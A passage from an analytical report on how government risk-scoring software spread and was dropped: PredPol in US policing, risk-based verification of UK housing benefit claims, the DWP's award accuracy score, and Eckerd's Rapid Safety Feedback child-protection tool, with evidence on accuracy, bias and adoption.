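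Some of this praise came from police departments whose contracts obliged them to promote the product, as Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013) pointed out. Departments got a discount in return for publicity or for referring other forces to the company. A chief who asked a colleague's opinion might therefore have reached someone with a contractual duty to recommend the software. In the cascade model, each early adoption reflects at least a little private evidence, but a testimonial given for a discount may reflect none.

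Federal money also helped PredPol spread. From 2009 the Justice Department gave grants to at least 11 cities, including PredPol customers Newark, Alhambra, Carlsbad and Temple Terrace, to experiment with predictive policing. The LAPD received $3 million for various projects. The grants supported predictive policing in general rather than PredPol, but they made PredPol cheaper to try and suggested that the federal government approved. In a survey published in 2014 by the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank of police chiefs, 38% of departments said they already used predictive policing, and 70% expected to within two to five years.

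Some departments were more cautious. San Francisco's police were invited early to try PredPol, but their chief information officer, Susan Merritt, doubted that it worked, and the force had not signed by late 2013. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that Oakland rejected the technology and that nearby Richmond cancelled its contract. Neither decision appears to have deterred buyers elsewhere, perhaps because few of them heard about it.

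Hardly any customers tested the software themselves. In late 2019 Beryl Lipton of MuckRock, a news site specialising in public records requests, asked for training and usage documents from more than 50 agencies known to have used the software. Some sent contracts, training materials or papers by PredPol's founders. None produced a validation study, according to Better Cities Project's *Policing by algorithm*, a reprint of Lipton's *It's PredPol, and it's going to reduce crime*. An agency might have run a test and not released it, but the replies match what departments said publicly. Brian Bubar, a captain in San Pablo, a Californian town of fewer than 40,000 people, recalled that the software was "just kind of delivered in our laps". San Pablo bought it in 2013 and let the subscription lapse in 2015.

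### What outsiders found

Extensive independent testing began only after PredPol left its forecasts on an unsecured server. The Markup and Gizmodo downloaded them and analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 American police agencies from 2018 to early 2021. They found that the more Black and Latino residents a neighbourhood had, the more crimes the software predicted there. In 27 of the 38 jurisdictions, low-income households were overrepresented in the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods. In the 11 places that released arrest records, arrests in targeted areas were no more frequent on days with a prediction than on days without one.

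The 2021 investigation did not test the forecasts' accuracy. Forecasts can match reported crime and still fall mostly on poor neighbourhoods, which was the company's defence. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "incomplete" and "erroneous", though the company accepted that the reports appeared to be its own. He said that the software used no information on race and relied on crimes reported by victims. But victims do not all report crimes at the same rate, and departments could choose which offences to include. Four of them used the software to forecast drug crimes, against the company's advice. Drug arrests depend heavily on where officers look, so forecasts based on them are open to the feedback that affects police data generally.

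PredPol's founders had known about the disparity. In a 2018 paper, they calculated that the algorithm would have sent two to four times as many patrols to Latino residents of Indianapolis as to white residents. They also devised a version that distributed patrols more evenly but was less accurate. MacDonald said the company did not adopt it because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". He said the company had not sent the paper to customers because it was independent academic work.

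The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) tested the forecasts' accuracy in Plainfield, New Jersey. The city was unusually suitable because its police had bought the forecasts but hardly used them, so patrols could not have deterred the predicted crimes. The Markup excluded the few boxes that officers had visited and compared the remaining 23,631 predictions, from February to December 2018, with crime reports.

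| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Share of predictions that were right | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that a prediction matched | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |

*The burglary count includes 37 boxes that officers did visit.*

The Markup concluded that the software was only slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". The low success rates make the software look worse than it was, because they depend heavily on the number of boxes. With 139 robberies and assaults and 5,722 boxes, even a perfect forecaster who placed one box on every crime would have been right only 2.4% of the time. The share of crimes matched is a fairer measure of skill. In Plainfield, which covers about six square miles, the same number of boxes placed at random would have matched roughly 2% of the robberies and assaults and 4% of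 the burglaries. The software did comfortably better than chance on robberies and assaults, and may have done so on burglaries, though that result rests on a handful of cases.

The success rate still matters to a police chief because visiting a box takes an officer's time. Officers who had gone to every robbery and assault box would have made about 180 visits for each one that coincided with a crime. The odds had been similar in the 2015 trial, where one box in a hundred coincided with a crime. The company did not answer The Markup's questions.

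Jabri studied what happens when police do patrol the boxes. In November 2019, police in a large urban jurisdiction that the study does not name added burglaries to the crimes that the software used. From then on, officers received a different set of boxes, but the software kept calculating the old set in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers had received before the change with similar ones that they no longer saw, after adjusting for differences in underlying risk.

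Police attention reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that crime moved to neighbouring boxes. Each district in that jurisdiction had 24 boxes a shift, so it would have to use the maps for about six weeks of day shifts to prevent three serious crimes. Jabri also found that the patrols widened racial gaps in arrests. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell without a comparable fall for Black people, and there were signs that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose.

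This is the best independent evidence that using PredPol did some good. It shows that sending officers to high-risk blocks deters some crime, as research on ordinary hot-spot patrols had already suggested, but not that a police force needed to buy software to find those blocks.

### How it ended

The software's decline began before most of this evidence existed. The Markup listed the dates for which it had valid predictions from each of the 38 agencies, which roughly show when each one started and stopped using the software. The data began in February 2018, so the 24 agencies whose records start that month may already have been customers for years.

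| Year | Agencies starting | Agencies stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, from March | 6 | 2 |
| 2019 | 8 | 7 |
| 2020 | 0 | 11 |

The list leaves out agencies with less than six months of predictions, so it misses short trials and any agency that started after July 2020. Some of the starts may also be renewals. MacDonald said that 38 was not an accurate count of the company's customers but declined to give another number.

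In a March 2019 review, the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General examined the software in the city where it had started and could not tell whether it reduced crime (*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, 2019). The department had two systems for recording the time officers spent in the boxes, and for one area the first showed 3,877 hours in a year and the second 901. Some boxes contained police stations, so time that patrol cars spent parked there counted as crime prevention. In January 2019 about three-quarters of the visits lasted less than a minute, which suggests that officers were mostly driving through. The inspector general advised the department to seek independent evaluations, nearly eight years after the department had begun using the software.

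Police agencies kept adopting PredPol after the review. Seven of the agencies on The Markup's list started using it between late March and December 2019, as many as in the year before. The LAPD kept the software, and Government Technology reported in October that the police commission had asked the inspector general to continue overseeing it. Other departments may not have read a report on Los Angeles, or may have seen its inconclusive findings as no reason to worry.

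The LAPD stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing its budget. That explanation is incomplete, because a year earlier the department had been getting the software free, although The Next Web (2019) mentioned a $50,000 payment for server maintenance. The department had also faced protests from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group. Ten other agencies on the list stopped in the same year, as the pandemic strained city finances and protests over police violence spread. No new agencies appear on the list by then, so the events of 2020 mainly led existing users to leave sooner.

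Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing in June 2020, but its police had already stopped using PredPol in 2017. The ban didn't lose the company a customer, but it made the 2017 decision harder to reverse and gave campaigners elsewhere an example.

Many departments had left because the software did not help them. Milpitas, in California, signed up in 2013, and a year later one of its lieutenants called the software "time consuming and impractical". Police in Tracy said it was not the program they had thought it was. Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers believed their own knowledge of crime trends led them to similar predictions. This is plausible, since the boxes stayed in much the same place for weeks. Unlike a caseworker with a fraud score, patrol officers could judge the product without a formal study, because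 they saw the forecasts every day and knew the streets. But each department had to find out for itself that the software did not help, usually after paying for a year or more.

By December 2021 only 15 of the 38 agencies were still customers, and two of those had stopped using the software. The company had renamed itself Geolitica that year and was turning to tools for monitoring patrol officers. It closed at the end of 2023, long after new adoptions had dwindled. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its remaining subscribers to SoundThinking's own crime forecasting product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the source code of the prediction model, but EFF, the digital rights group, pointed out that SoundThinking had already bought PredPol's rival HunchLab in 2018.

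By contrast, the German state of Baden-Württemberg paid for one test on behalf of all its police before deciding whether to extend forecasting software to every region. The software, PRECOBS, is a German program that also forecasts burglaries from recent ones nearby. The state began a pilot in the Stuttgart and Karlsruhe police regions in 2015 and commissioned criminologists at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg to evaluate it. They found that any effect on burglary was probably moderate and hard to separate from normal variation. The state continued the pilot for a time after the evaluation, then dropped the software in 2019.

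## Risk-based verification: scoring housing benefit claims in British councils

Housing benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent. British councils assess the claims and recover the money from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), but they can lose some of it if they don't check claims to the required standard. Councils used to ask every claimant for original documents. Risk-based verification let them ask for less proof from claimants whom software scored as low risk and more from those scored as high risk. It spread after the DWP gave every council permission to use it, whereas PredPol's makers had to persuade police departments one at a time.

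### How a claim got its label

Staff entered a claim, and bought-in software compared its details with those of past claims that had proved fraudulent or wrong. The software returned a label of low, medium or high risk, which decided how much proof the claimant had to supply. medConfidential's *Risk Based Verification* (2020), a critical review by a privacy campaign, draws on council policies that describe the system roughly as follows:

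| Label | Share of claims | Share of checking effort | What the claimant supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% at most | Little or none | Few documents, or none for some items |
| Medium | 25% | 25% | Photocopies or scans |
| High | 20% | 75% | Originals, and sometimes a credit check, a recorded interview or a home visit |

A high-risk claim got almost four times as much checking as a medium-risk one. At Cherwell District Council and Aylesbury Vale, staff could raise a claim's risk label with a senior colleague's approval but could not lower it. Councils did not tell claimants their labels, and claimants had no way to appeal.

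Most councils chose from a few suppliers. Coactiva was one of the largest. The credit reference agency now called TransUnion bought it in 2014. Coactiva's main rival was Xantura, a data analytics firm. Capita, Civica and Northgate offered risk scoring with the benefits systems that many councils already used.

The suppliers kept their formulas secret. Xantura advertised a model with about 50 variables. *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, an investigation by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, lists some of them, including age, gender, number of children, sick pay, previous claims and a profile of the claimant's postcode. One postcode profile, "Ethnicity Central", covered areas with many residents from non-white ethnic groups.

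Xantura described its high-risk group as mostly couples aged 35 to 54, many of them out of work or working part-time with some other income. It described its low-risk group as mostly single men under 25 on out-of-work benefits. A couple with irregular earnings has more figures to get wrong than a single man with no earnings, so the model may have been finding complicated claims as much as dishonest ones.

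The fixed shares also limited how accurate the labels could be. If 5% of a council's claims contain fraud or error and the software labels 20% of claims high risk, at most one in four of those labels can be right. Councils didn't always match the shares, and in Leeds the high-risk group was as small as 13%. A council that judged its software by the shares alone would have accepted any program that sorted claims in the right proportions, whether or not its labels were accurate.

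### Permission from the department

The department had allowed some councils to pilot the method before 2011, apparently through letters exempting them from the normal rules. According to TransUnion's *DWP has stated that Audit instructions regarding RBV will be agreed* (2011), two department officials told the supplier's customer user group that May that there would be no more exemption letters, but that the department was "in favour of a risk based approach to verification" and would seek agreement with auditors. The supplier's existing customers therefore knew, before the department issued its guidance, that wider approval was likely.

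It came later in 2011, as circular HB/CTB S11/2011. DWP's *Housing Benefit subsidy circulars 2011* (2011) lists it among the rules on the money that councils receive from central government, which is why councils needed it. A council that had cut its checks without permission would have put that money at risk. From April 2012 any council could use the method if it met the department's conditions:

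- It had to write a policy stating what evidence it would require for each risk category.
- Its audit committee had to approve the policy, and its chief finance officer had to sign it off.
- It had to keep the risk categories out of public documents.
- It had to establish a "robust baseline" for measuring the effect of the change, though it could choose the baseline itself.
- Its auditors had to check claims against the policy each year.

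Department guidance also set the 55, 25 and 20 percent shares. In 2016 the department reminded councils that the scheme should be cost neutral, so any staff time saved on low-risk claims had to go into checking higher-risk ones.

None of these conditions required a council to test whether the labels were accurate, or whether they fell more heavily on women, disabled people or particular ethnic groups. The baseline could not replace such a test. Suppose software assigns labels at random and 5% of claims in every group are wrong. If full checks catch 80% of wrong claims and light checks catch 20%, staff will find errors in 4% of high-risk claims and 1% of low-risk ones. The high-risk group will look four times as risky even though the labels are random. Some councils afterwards checked the labels using blind samples, but medConfidential found none that monitored effects on different groups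 of claimants.

The auditors' task was just as narrow. Under Cherwell's policy, they checked that staff had obtained the evidence each claim's label required, but did not have to check whether the label was right. They checked the evidence because any missing items could cost the council money, which also gave officers a financial reason to follow labels they doubted.

Some evidence supported the permission. In March 2012 Leeds City Council's officers reported that the models in the department's research had taken two years to develop and had undergone "rigorous statistical evaluation". A TransUnion spokesperson said in ITPro's *Automated software proves faulty for councils* that the company had worked with the department for years to develop and test its service, and that officials had scrutinised the pilot results before issuing the circular. So at least one product probably had a real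 trial, though its supplier helped to run it. But the department did not give councils its own models and said it endorsed no product. A council that chose another supplier could not tell whether the department's evaluation applied to the product it was buying.

### Learning, imitation or permission

Several councils moved too early to have waited for results from the first users, so they were probably not learning from one another. Leeds reported to its audit committee in March 2012, Oxford was due to decide on 4 April, and Ealing's policy is also dated April. Oxford City Council's *Housing Benefit Risk Based Verification Policy* refers to the department's advice that councils taking this approach must have a policy. Leeds cited the department's research and noted that the department's Jobcentres already used reduced checks.

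In DWP's *Local Authority Insight Survey*, conducted between October and December 2012, 30 of 209 councils said they were using risk-based verification, and another 25% intended to. Of the 30, 24 used an outside supplier's software and six scored claims by hand, with one apparently doing both. Sixteen thought the method had reduced fraud and error, while 12 said it was too early to tell. One dissatisfied council said it did not know what profile its supplier used to identify risk.

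The 14% already using the method and the 25% planning to do so add up to 39%, slightly more than the highest later estimate of its use. Many councils had therefore decided to use it before even the existing users knew whether it worked. This suggests that councils were responding to permission more than they were learning from results.

Some of the first councils to use the method may have copied their neighbours. A third of councils in the East of England and in Wales were using it, but none in Scotland or the South West were. A supplier with salespeople in only some regions would have produced the same pattern, and the survey results are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

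The department later provided funding as well. City of York Council's *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2015) records that the department had offered the tool free under a scheme to reduce fraud and error. This resembles what political scientists call coercion but is milder, because a higher government made adoption possible and then cheap without requiring it.

Some of the councils' reasoning was also similar, particularly on equality. Harrow stated in 2013 that it could not identify in advance who would fall into each risk group, yet concluded that no protected group would suffer disproportionately. Ealing argued in 2018 that the effect would be neutral because the software scored everyone, which is wrong because a test that everyone takes can still disadvantage some groups. Medway stated in 2017 that its model took no account of protected characteristics, but at least one supplier's model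 did use age and gender.

In 2019 the Legal Education Foundation asked two barristers, Robin Allen and Dee Masters, for an opinion. They called the equality assessments they had seen very superficial and thought it "not fanciful" that the scoring might be discriminatory, which was a reason to test the scoring but not a finding of discrimination.

### Whether one council in three used it

Big Brother Watch writes that one council in three used risk-based verification "at one time", without giving a date. The figure resembles one in The Guardian's *One in three councils using algorithms to make welfare decisions*, from October 2019, which reported software contracts at 140 of 408 councils. But those contracts also covered other software, including tools to prevent child abuse and allocate school places. TransUnion said it checked benefit claims for about 70 councils, and Xantura had about 70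 customers, which add up to about 140. Xantura also sold child-protection models, so some of its customers may never have used its software to score benefit claims.

Big Brother Watch (2021) made a more direct count in July 2021, after sending more than 2,000 freedom of information requests to over 400 local authorities.

| Date | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2012 | 30 of 209 councils (14%) | Councils that said they used risk-based verification |
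| October 2019 | 140 of 408 councils (34%) | Councils with contracts for several kinds of algorithm |
| July 2021 | Over 50 councils, after about 30 had dropped it in four years | Councils using risk-based verification |

The 2021 figures imply that about 80 councils, or one in five, had used the method at some point since 2017. Any that dropped it before 2017 would raise the total, so one in three is possible for the whole period. The one-in-three figure is better read as an upper estimate than as a measured peak.

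### Why councils gave it up

Universal Credit was a major reason that risk-based verification became less useful to councils. This national benefit, which the department runs itself, gradually replaced housing benefit for most people of working age, so councils received fewer new claims to score. The remaining claims were often for supported or temporary accommodation, which Harrow normally treated as medium or high risk anyway. Harrow noted that these claimants gained nothing from the scheme. Councils were therefore paying a fixed fee to score fewer claims, many of which needed close checking whatever risk level the software assigned.

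Some councils also looked at their own results. Manchester reviewed the method as part of its annual audit and decided in March 2019 to stop using it, saving £14,000 a year. That September, North Tyneside dropped TransUnion's software, which it had used since 2015. Most of the claims the software had labelled high risk were lower risk, and staff usually could not tell why it had labelled them that way. The council's report concluded that "there was no reason for the payment to be withheld", although claimants had waited longer for their money. North Tyneside also gave falling claim numbers and better data from the department as reasons for its decision.

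TransUnion replied that councils ultimately decided how to classify risk groups and could monitor accuracy themselves. But councils could not see how the software weighted each fact about a claimant. The department endorsed no product, and no one had clear responsibility for a wrong label.

About 20 councils had stopped using algorithms in benefit and welfare decisions by August 2020, according to Marsh's Guardian article *Councils scrapping use of algorithms in benefit and welfare decisions* (2020). The Next Web (2020) reported two of the reasons, citing researchers at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab. One tool had wrongly flagged low-risk claims, and another had made no difference to the council's work.

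According to Gedling Borough Council (2021), TransUnion then confirmed in writing that it would end the service from 1 October 2021 because the scheme was no longer financially viable. Gedling considered another supplier and a system of its own, then chose to assess claims case by case. The council saved £15,805 a year, enough to pay for about 740 full reviews of existing claims at the department's 2020 rate of £21.43 each.

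Campaigners had less influence on councils' decisions to drop risk-based verification than the timing might suggest. Gedling made its decision on 15 June 2021, five weeks before Big Brother Watch published its findings, and about 30 councils had also dropped the method before publication. Earlier press coverage may have made some councils more cautious, but the reasons councils recorded were mostly cost, falling claim numbers and poor results.

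Risk-based verification continued after TransUnion left. Ealing renewed its policy in April 2023, according to Open Council Network's *Risk Based Valuation Policy* (2023). In March 2025 officers at Cherwell District Council proposed its *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2025) for another year. Cherwell had used Xantura, so TransUnion's withdrawal gave it no reason to stop.

### The regulator's inquiry

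In July 2021 Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The ICO questioned suppliers, the department and 11 councils, chosen for their location and the size of their benefits workload. In January 2023 a deputy commissioner announced that the inquiry had found no evidence that claimants had been harmed or had lost money (Bonner, 2023). It also found that staff were meaningfully involved before any final decision on entitlement. Many suppliers described their products as simple algorithms rather than AI.

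That finding is hard to reconcile with North Tyneside's report of delayed claims. The council had stopped using the software by then, and a sample of 11 could easily miss such cases. Human involvement in the final decision was also a weak safeguard, because the label had already determined how much proof the claimant had to provide. At councils such as Cherwell, staff could not lower a claim's risk label.

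The ICO's inquiry left councils to judge for themselves whether the scoring was useful enough to justify the intrusion (ICO, *Inquiry Closure Record*). The ICO used none of its regulatory powers and sent advice instead. In a reply to an information request, ICO (2023) confirmed that the inquiry had also considered the department's own systems, but withheld its letter to the department and some of its findings. The department nevertheless cited the inquiry in its annual report as evidence that its algorithms caused no undue harm.

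No auditor or regulator appears to have ordered a council to stop using risk-based verification. Manchester council's own audit of its spending did lead to a withdrawal. The ICO's result came more than a year after the largest supplier had left the market.

### The department's own score

While councils were dropping their risk-based verification software, which sorted new claims, the department was preparing a national score for people already receiving housing benefit. The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative ranks these people by the chance that their circumstances have changed. Councils then carry out a full review of the highest-ranked cases, asking claimants for fresh evidence and recalculating their payments.

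DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2020) required councils to review the top 400,000 cases from April 2020, with £21.43 in funding per review. During the pandemic, the department relaunched the scheme as voluntary for the rest of the financial year, with a target of 200,000 reviews. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020) instructed participating councils to use its score "rather than any other risk indicators" they had used before. The department planned to make the scheme compulsory again in 2021–22, and Big Brother Watch dates the obligation from 2022.

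In a 2019 pilot, 16 councils reviewed cases scored as high-risk or medium-risk. The reviews changed the claimant's entitlement in 64% of the high-risk cases and 22% of the medium-risk ones. The pilot is better evidence than most councils had for the software they bought, because staff gave both groups a full review. It shows that the score could rank cases, at least between those two groups and in those councils.

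The pilot does not show how many changes the score missed, because it did not report on low-risk cases. A changed entitlement is not proof of fraud, or even of a mistake by the claimant. The pilot also did not compare the score with the councils' own indicators, which the department was telling them to stop using for these reviews, and it gave no results by age, sex or ethnicity. One of the department's simpler checks did better. In 2019, 365 councils reviewed 72,000 self-employed claimants whose declared earnings had not changed for more than a year, and 75% of the reviews changed the benefit. That rule covers only self-employed people, so it could not replace the score, but it shows that a high success rate did not require a complex model.

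The score did much worse in national use than in the pilot. Big Brother Watch found that only 34% of full reviews led to a change, and that almost 380,000 people on the correct benefit had gone through a full review over three years. It gives the pilot's result as 68%, for overpayments, and the department gives 64%, for all changes, but the drop is large on either figure.

One possible explanation is the size of the quota. The 400,000 cases are roughly the top sixth of all housing benefit claims, and may include many that the pilot would not have counted as high risk. If 29% of the reviewed cases resembled the pilot's high-risk group and 71% its medium-risk group, the expected success rate would be (0.29 × 64%) + (0.71 × 22%), or about 34%. This is only an illustration, and claimants may also have changed since 2019, partly because earlier reviews had already corrected many of the worst cases.

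The Canary (2024) put the cost of checks that saved no money at about £4.4 million. At £21.43 each, that would pay for about 205,000 reviews, close to Big Brother Watch's estimate of 200,000 more fruitless reviews than the department had expected from the pilot. At the same rate, all 380,000 fruitless reviews would have cost about £8.1 million.

Claimants usually have a month to send their documents, and councils can suspend and then cancel the benefit of those who don't reply. Thousands of people have lost payments this way. Big Brother Watch found that, in the councils with the most claimants, reviews fell most heavily on working-age men. That could reflect real differences in risk, but the department uses age and gender in the model and had concluded that a disproportionate effect was unlikely.

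Jake Hurfurt, Big Brother Watch's head of research, told the New Statesman that this central scoring was one reason why local scoring had declined. The two systems dealt with different stages of a claim, so one could not simply replace the other, but a council that had to staff compulsory reviews had less reason to pay for a second score. Manchester and North Tyneside could drop their software when they were dissatisfied with it. Under the national scheme, a council can usually skip a flagged claimant only if it has reviewed that person recently, and it must then move on to the next name on the department's list.

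## Rapid Safety Feedback: a Florida child-protection tool sold to other states

Rapid Safety Feedback scored children known to child-protection agencies by how closely their cases resembled earlier cases of death or serious injury. Experienced staff then reread the files with the highest scores. The service began in one Florida county in January 2013, and by 2021 agencies in eleven other states had worked with its maker. As with PredPol, the main evidence was a before-and-after comparison, but the figures were more striking. Child deaths had apparently fallen from nine in three years to none in the next three.

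### Nine deaths in Hillsborough County

Between 2009 and 2011, nine children under three died from maltreatment in Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa. Eight of them were living at home and had open cases with child protective services. The state responded by replacing the organisation that ran the county's child-protection services with Eckerd, a charity, which took over in July 2012. In *The Heroin Epidemic and Parental Substance Abuse*, Lindert (2016), Eckerd's senior quality director, told a congressional subcommittee how Eckerd had done this work.

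Eckerd's staff first studied the nine deaths, then read every open case in the county, about 1,500 families with more than 3,000 children. The families in which a child had died or suffered serious injury tended to have a child under three, young parents, an unmarried partner in the home, and a history of abuse, violence or drug use. The staff also found recurring faults in the casework, such as weak safety plans and poor supervision.

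Mindshare Technology, a Tampa software company, then used the state's past records to build a model that estimated a child's risk of a life-threatening episode. The model ran each day on new investigations and cases. Eckerd's reviewers read each flagged file and answered a short list of questions about the casework. If an answer worried them, they met the caseworker and supervisor the same day and agreed on a response, such as an earlier home visit or, in some cases, removing the child. They followed the case until the danger had passed, the agency closed it or the child turned three.

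The reviewers mattered at least as much as the model. Lindert said that an agency with only a list of high-risk cases has just managed to "identify the train that's coming at you". When an experienced reviewer reads the file first, a false alarm takes a few hours of work, so the method can tolerate many false alarms if there are enough reviewers to read the flagged cases.

### Whether the tool stopped the deaths

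Lindert testified that no child in the population Eckerd served had died from maltreatment in the three years after the launch. A county that adopts a tool after a terrible run should expect some improvement anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: part of what makes a bad period bad is chance, and the chance part is unlikely to repeat itself. If deaths occur independently of one another, at a steady average of m a year, then:

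P(no deaths in a year) = e^(−m)

Where one death a year is expected, a year with none happens 37% of the time.

Suppose 50 counties each average one such death a year. In any given year, about four of them will have three or more deaths by chance, with an average of 3.3. Alarmed, all four buy a tool that does nothing. The next year they average one death each, a fall of 70%. There is an 84% chance that at least one of the four has no deaths that year, and its officials can truthfully tell other counties that the deaths stopped after they bought the tool.

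Hillsborough's good run lasted three years, which is harder to put down to luck.

| True average, deaths a year | Chance of nine or more in three years | Chance of none in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 54% | 0.01% |

No single average number of deaths per year makes both the bad years and the good years likely. The first column of percentages is a little misleading, though. Eckerd came to Hillsborough because no other Florida county had lost so many children so quickly, and with enough counties and years, one county will have a very unlucky run. Even so, something besides luck probably changed, either in the county or in how Eckerd counted deaths.

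The claim that the deaths had stopped left out four infants who died in Hillsborough in 2015. Two died while the sheriff's office was still investigating, before Eckerd would have taken on the case. The other two deaths were sleep-related, and the sheriff's office did not class them as abuse or neglect. Leaving out all four is defensible, since eight of the nine earlier deaths were in open cases, but a buyer who heard the claim would not have known about them. Lindert also gave no figure for 2012. If the deaths had already stopped that year, the software could not have been the reason.

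Even if the improvement was real, the score may not have caused it. Within a few months of the launch, Eckerd had also replaced the previous organisation, read every open case and begun coaching caseworkers, and any of these changes might have saved lives. The reported improvements of 35% in supervisory reviews and 25% in safety plans come from Eckerd's own website.

### From Tampa to other states

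Congress had set up a national commission to find ways of preventing such deaths. Mindshare's founder testified at its hearing in Tampa, which more than 200 people attended or listened to (Commission to Eliminate Child Abuse and Neglect Fatalities, 2014). In its final report, in March 2016, the commission profiled Hillsborough admiringly and called the combination of data and intensive review "different and promising". It explained in a note to the profile that it endorsed no specific product.

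That note probably had little influence compared with the recommendations. The Commission to Eliminate Child Abuse and Neglect Fatalities urged every state to review five years of child deaths, identify what the cases had in common, and find the children now in the system who were most at risk. Eckerd had done more or less this, and was selling it for about $200,000 to start and $90,000 a year. In the same report, the commission conceded that there were few evidence-based programmes for families at risk of a fatality, and limited knowledge of whether they prevented deaths.

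An article in the Chronicle of Social Change, a child-welfare news site, listed seven states' work on Rapid Safety Feedback as progress on the commission's recommendations. Eckerd told the site that three more states had joined.

Prevent Child Abuse America's *National Partnership to Reinvent Child Welfare Expands to Additional States* lists David Sanders, who chaired the commission, as an executive vice president of the foundation Casey Family Programs. Casey was also the main funder of the office that promoted the commission's recommendations, according to the National Center for Fatality Review and Prevention. Eckerd was working with Casey on what Lindert called an independent evaluation. Casey wasn't selling the tool, but its close ties to the commission meant it was not the most detached judge of a method the commission had held up as an example. The evaluation was still under way in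 May 2016, when Eckerd was already preparing the tool for five other states.

Eckerd publicised other governments' interest in the tool. Its *Florida Leverages Predictive Analytics to Prevent Child Fatalities* credited the tool with "tremendous success" in reducing deaths and added that a Los Angeles County commission had named it a best practice. When Oklahoma signed up, Eckerd announced the state as the "latest government entity" to use it. Eckerd's *Texas Moves Towards Intervention Before Tragedy Strikes* reported that the Texas agency had been in contact, though Texas does not seem to have adopted the tool.

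*Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a 2021 survey for the American Civil Liberties Union by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, gives the fullest record of who used the tool. The table adds dates from Lindert's testimony and press reports.

| State | First use, or first known work with Eckerd | Position in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | January 2013 in Hillsborough, later statewide | In use |
| Nevada | By 2015 | Gone from Eckerd's website; may never have used it |
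| Illinois | By May 2016 | Stopped December 2017 |
| Alaska | By May 2016 | Stopped 2018 |
| Maine | March 2016 | In use |
| Oklahoma | 2016, in Oklahoma County | Stopped, date unknown |
| Connecticut | October 2016 | Apparently stopped in 2019 or 2020 |
| Louisiana | By 2017 | Stopped September 2019 |
| Tennessee | By 2017 | Gone from Eckerd's website |
| Indiana | January 2018 | In use |
| Ohio | Early 2018 | Stopped, date unknown |
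| New Hampshire | Unknown | In use |

In December 2017, Eckerd listed Ohio and Indiana among the states currently using the program, although neither had yet gone live.

### What happened in Illinois

The tool reached Illinois with help from a personal connection. George Sheldon had run Florida's child welfare agency before he became director of the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services. Under him, the department gave Eckerd and Mindshare a contract without competition. Sunshine State News, a Florida outlet, put the contract at $375,000 and listed it among several deals with people and firms from Sheldon's home state.

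Illinois used the tool differently from Hillsborough, scoring every child who was the subject of an abuse allegation to the state's hotline, more than 150,000 cases in two years. Staff saw each score as a percentage, which Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) describes as the child's risk of harm over the next two years. About 4,100 children scored 90% or more. Caseworkers were "alarmed and overwhelmed" by the alerts, according to a Chicago Tribune passage quoted by the Chronicle of Social Change.

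Taken literally, those scores meant that at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would die or suffer serious injury within two years. *An Analysis of Child Deaths and Intact Family Services* (Children and Family Research Center, 2018) cites a Tribune count of 15 deaths from abuse or neglect between 2012 and 2016 in homes receiving the state's "intact family" services. That count covers one programme and leaves out injuries, so it isn't directly comparable. But even if all 15 children had been among the 4,100, more than 99% of the flags would have been on children who did not die.

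The charity, by then renamed Eckerd Connects, answered that 4,100 was less than 3% of the cases it had analysed. It also said that a score showed how closely a child matched past cases and did not predict death or injury. Eckerd had corrected confusing wording on the department's screens. Its explanation of the score is a reasonable account of what such a model does, but it makes the score much less useful to a caseworker. A child can closely resemble the children who died and still be in little danger, because young parents, drug use and a new partner are common in the families the agency sees.

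New York City's child-welfare agency uses a model for much the same purpose, but its target is easier to predict. Samant and colleagues report that it predicts substantiated physical or sexual abuse within 18 months, which is more common than death, and that the scores go to a quality-assurance unit.

The Illinois software also missed children who died. Neither Semaj Crosby nor Itachi Boyle, both under two, had a high-risk score, although the department had investigated their families several times. The Associated Press (2017), summarising the Tribune's findings, reported that the system had many data-entry errors in two of the cases. The program also failed to link investigations of a child with those of siblings or of other adults in the home. Eckerd blamed the department's data and said better information would have produced different results.

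Two missed deaths are a poor measure of the tool's accuracy. A better measure would be the share of all deaths and serious injuries that occurred in cases with the top 3% of scores. If that share were half, the tool would have been far better than chance but still missed half the cases. Eckerd did not give the figure in its reply. A local validation before the department signed would have produced it, and would probably have revealed the broken links between siblings' files.

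Los Angeles County did something similar with a screening tool from another supplier, SAS. The pilot produced 3,829 false positives, and the county announced in 2017 that it had ended the project.

Eckerd also said it recommended giving scores to experienced reviewers trained in its method, not to front-line caseworkers. If so, Illinois had made what Dolowitz and Marsh call an incomplete transfer, because it bought the scores without having enough of the kind of reviewers who had made them usable in Hillsborough.

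Sheldon resigned in mid-2017, after Semaj Crosby's death and during an ethics investigation. By December the new director, Beverly Walker, had decided to end the program, which cost $366,000, according to the Associated Press. Walker told the Tribune that it "didn't seem to be predicting much". The department turned to improving its records, looking for a better way to link investigations and for a change in the law that would let it keep unproven allegations on file.

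### The other departures

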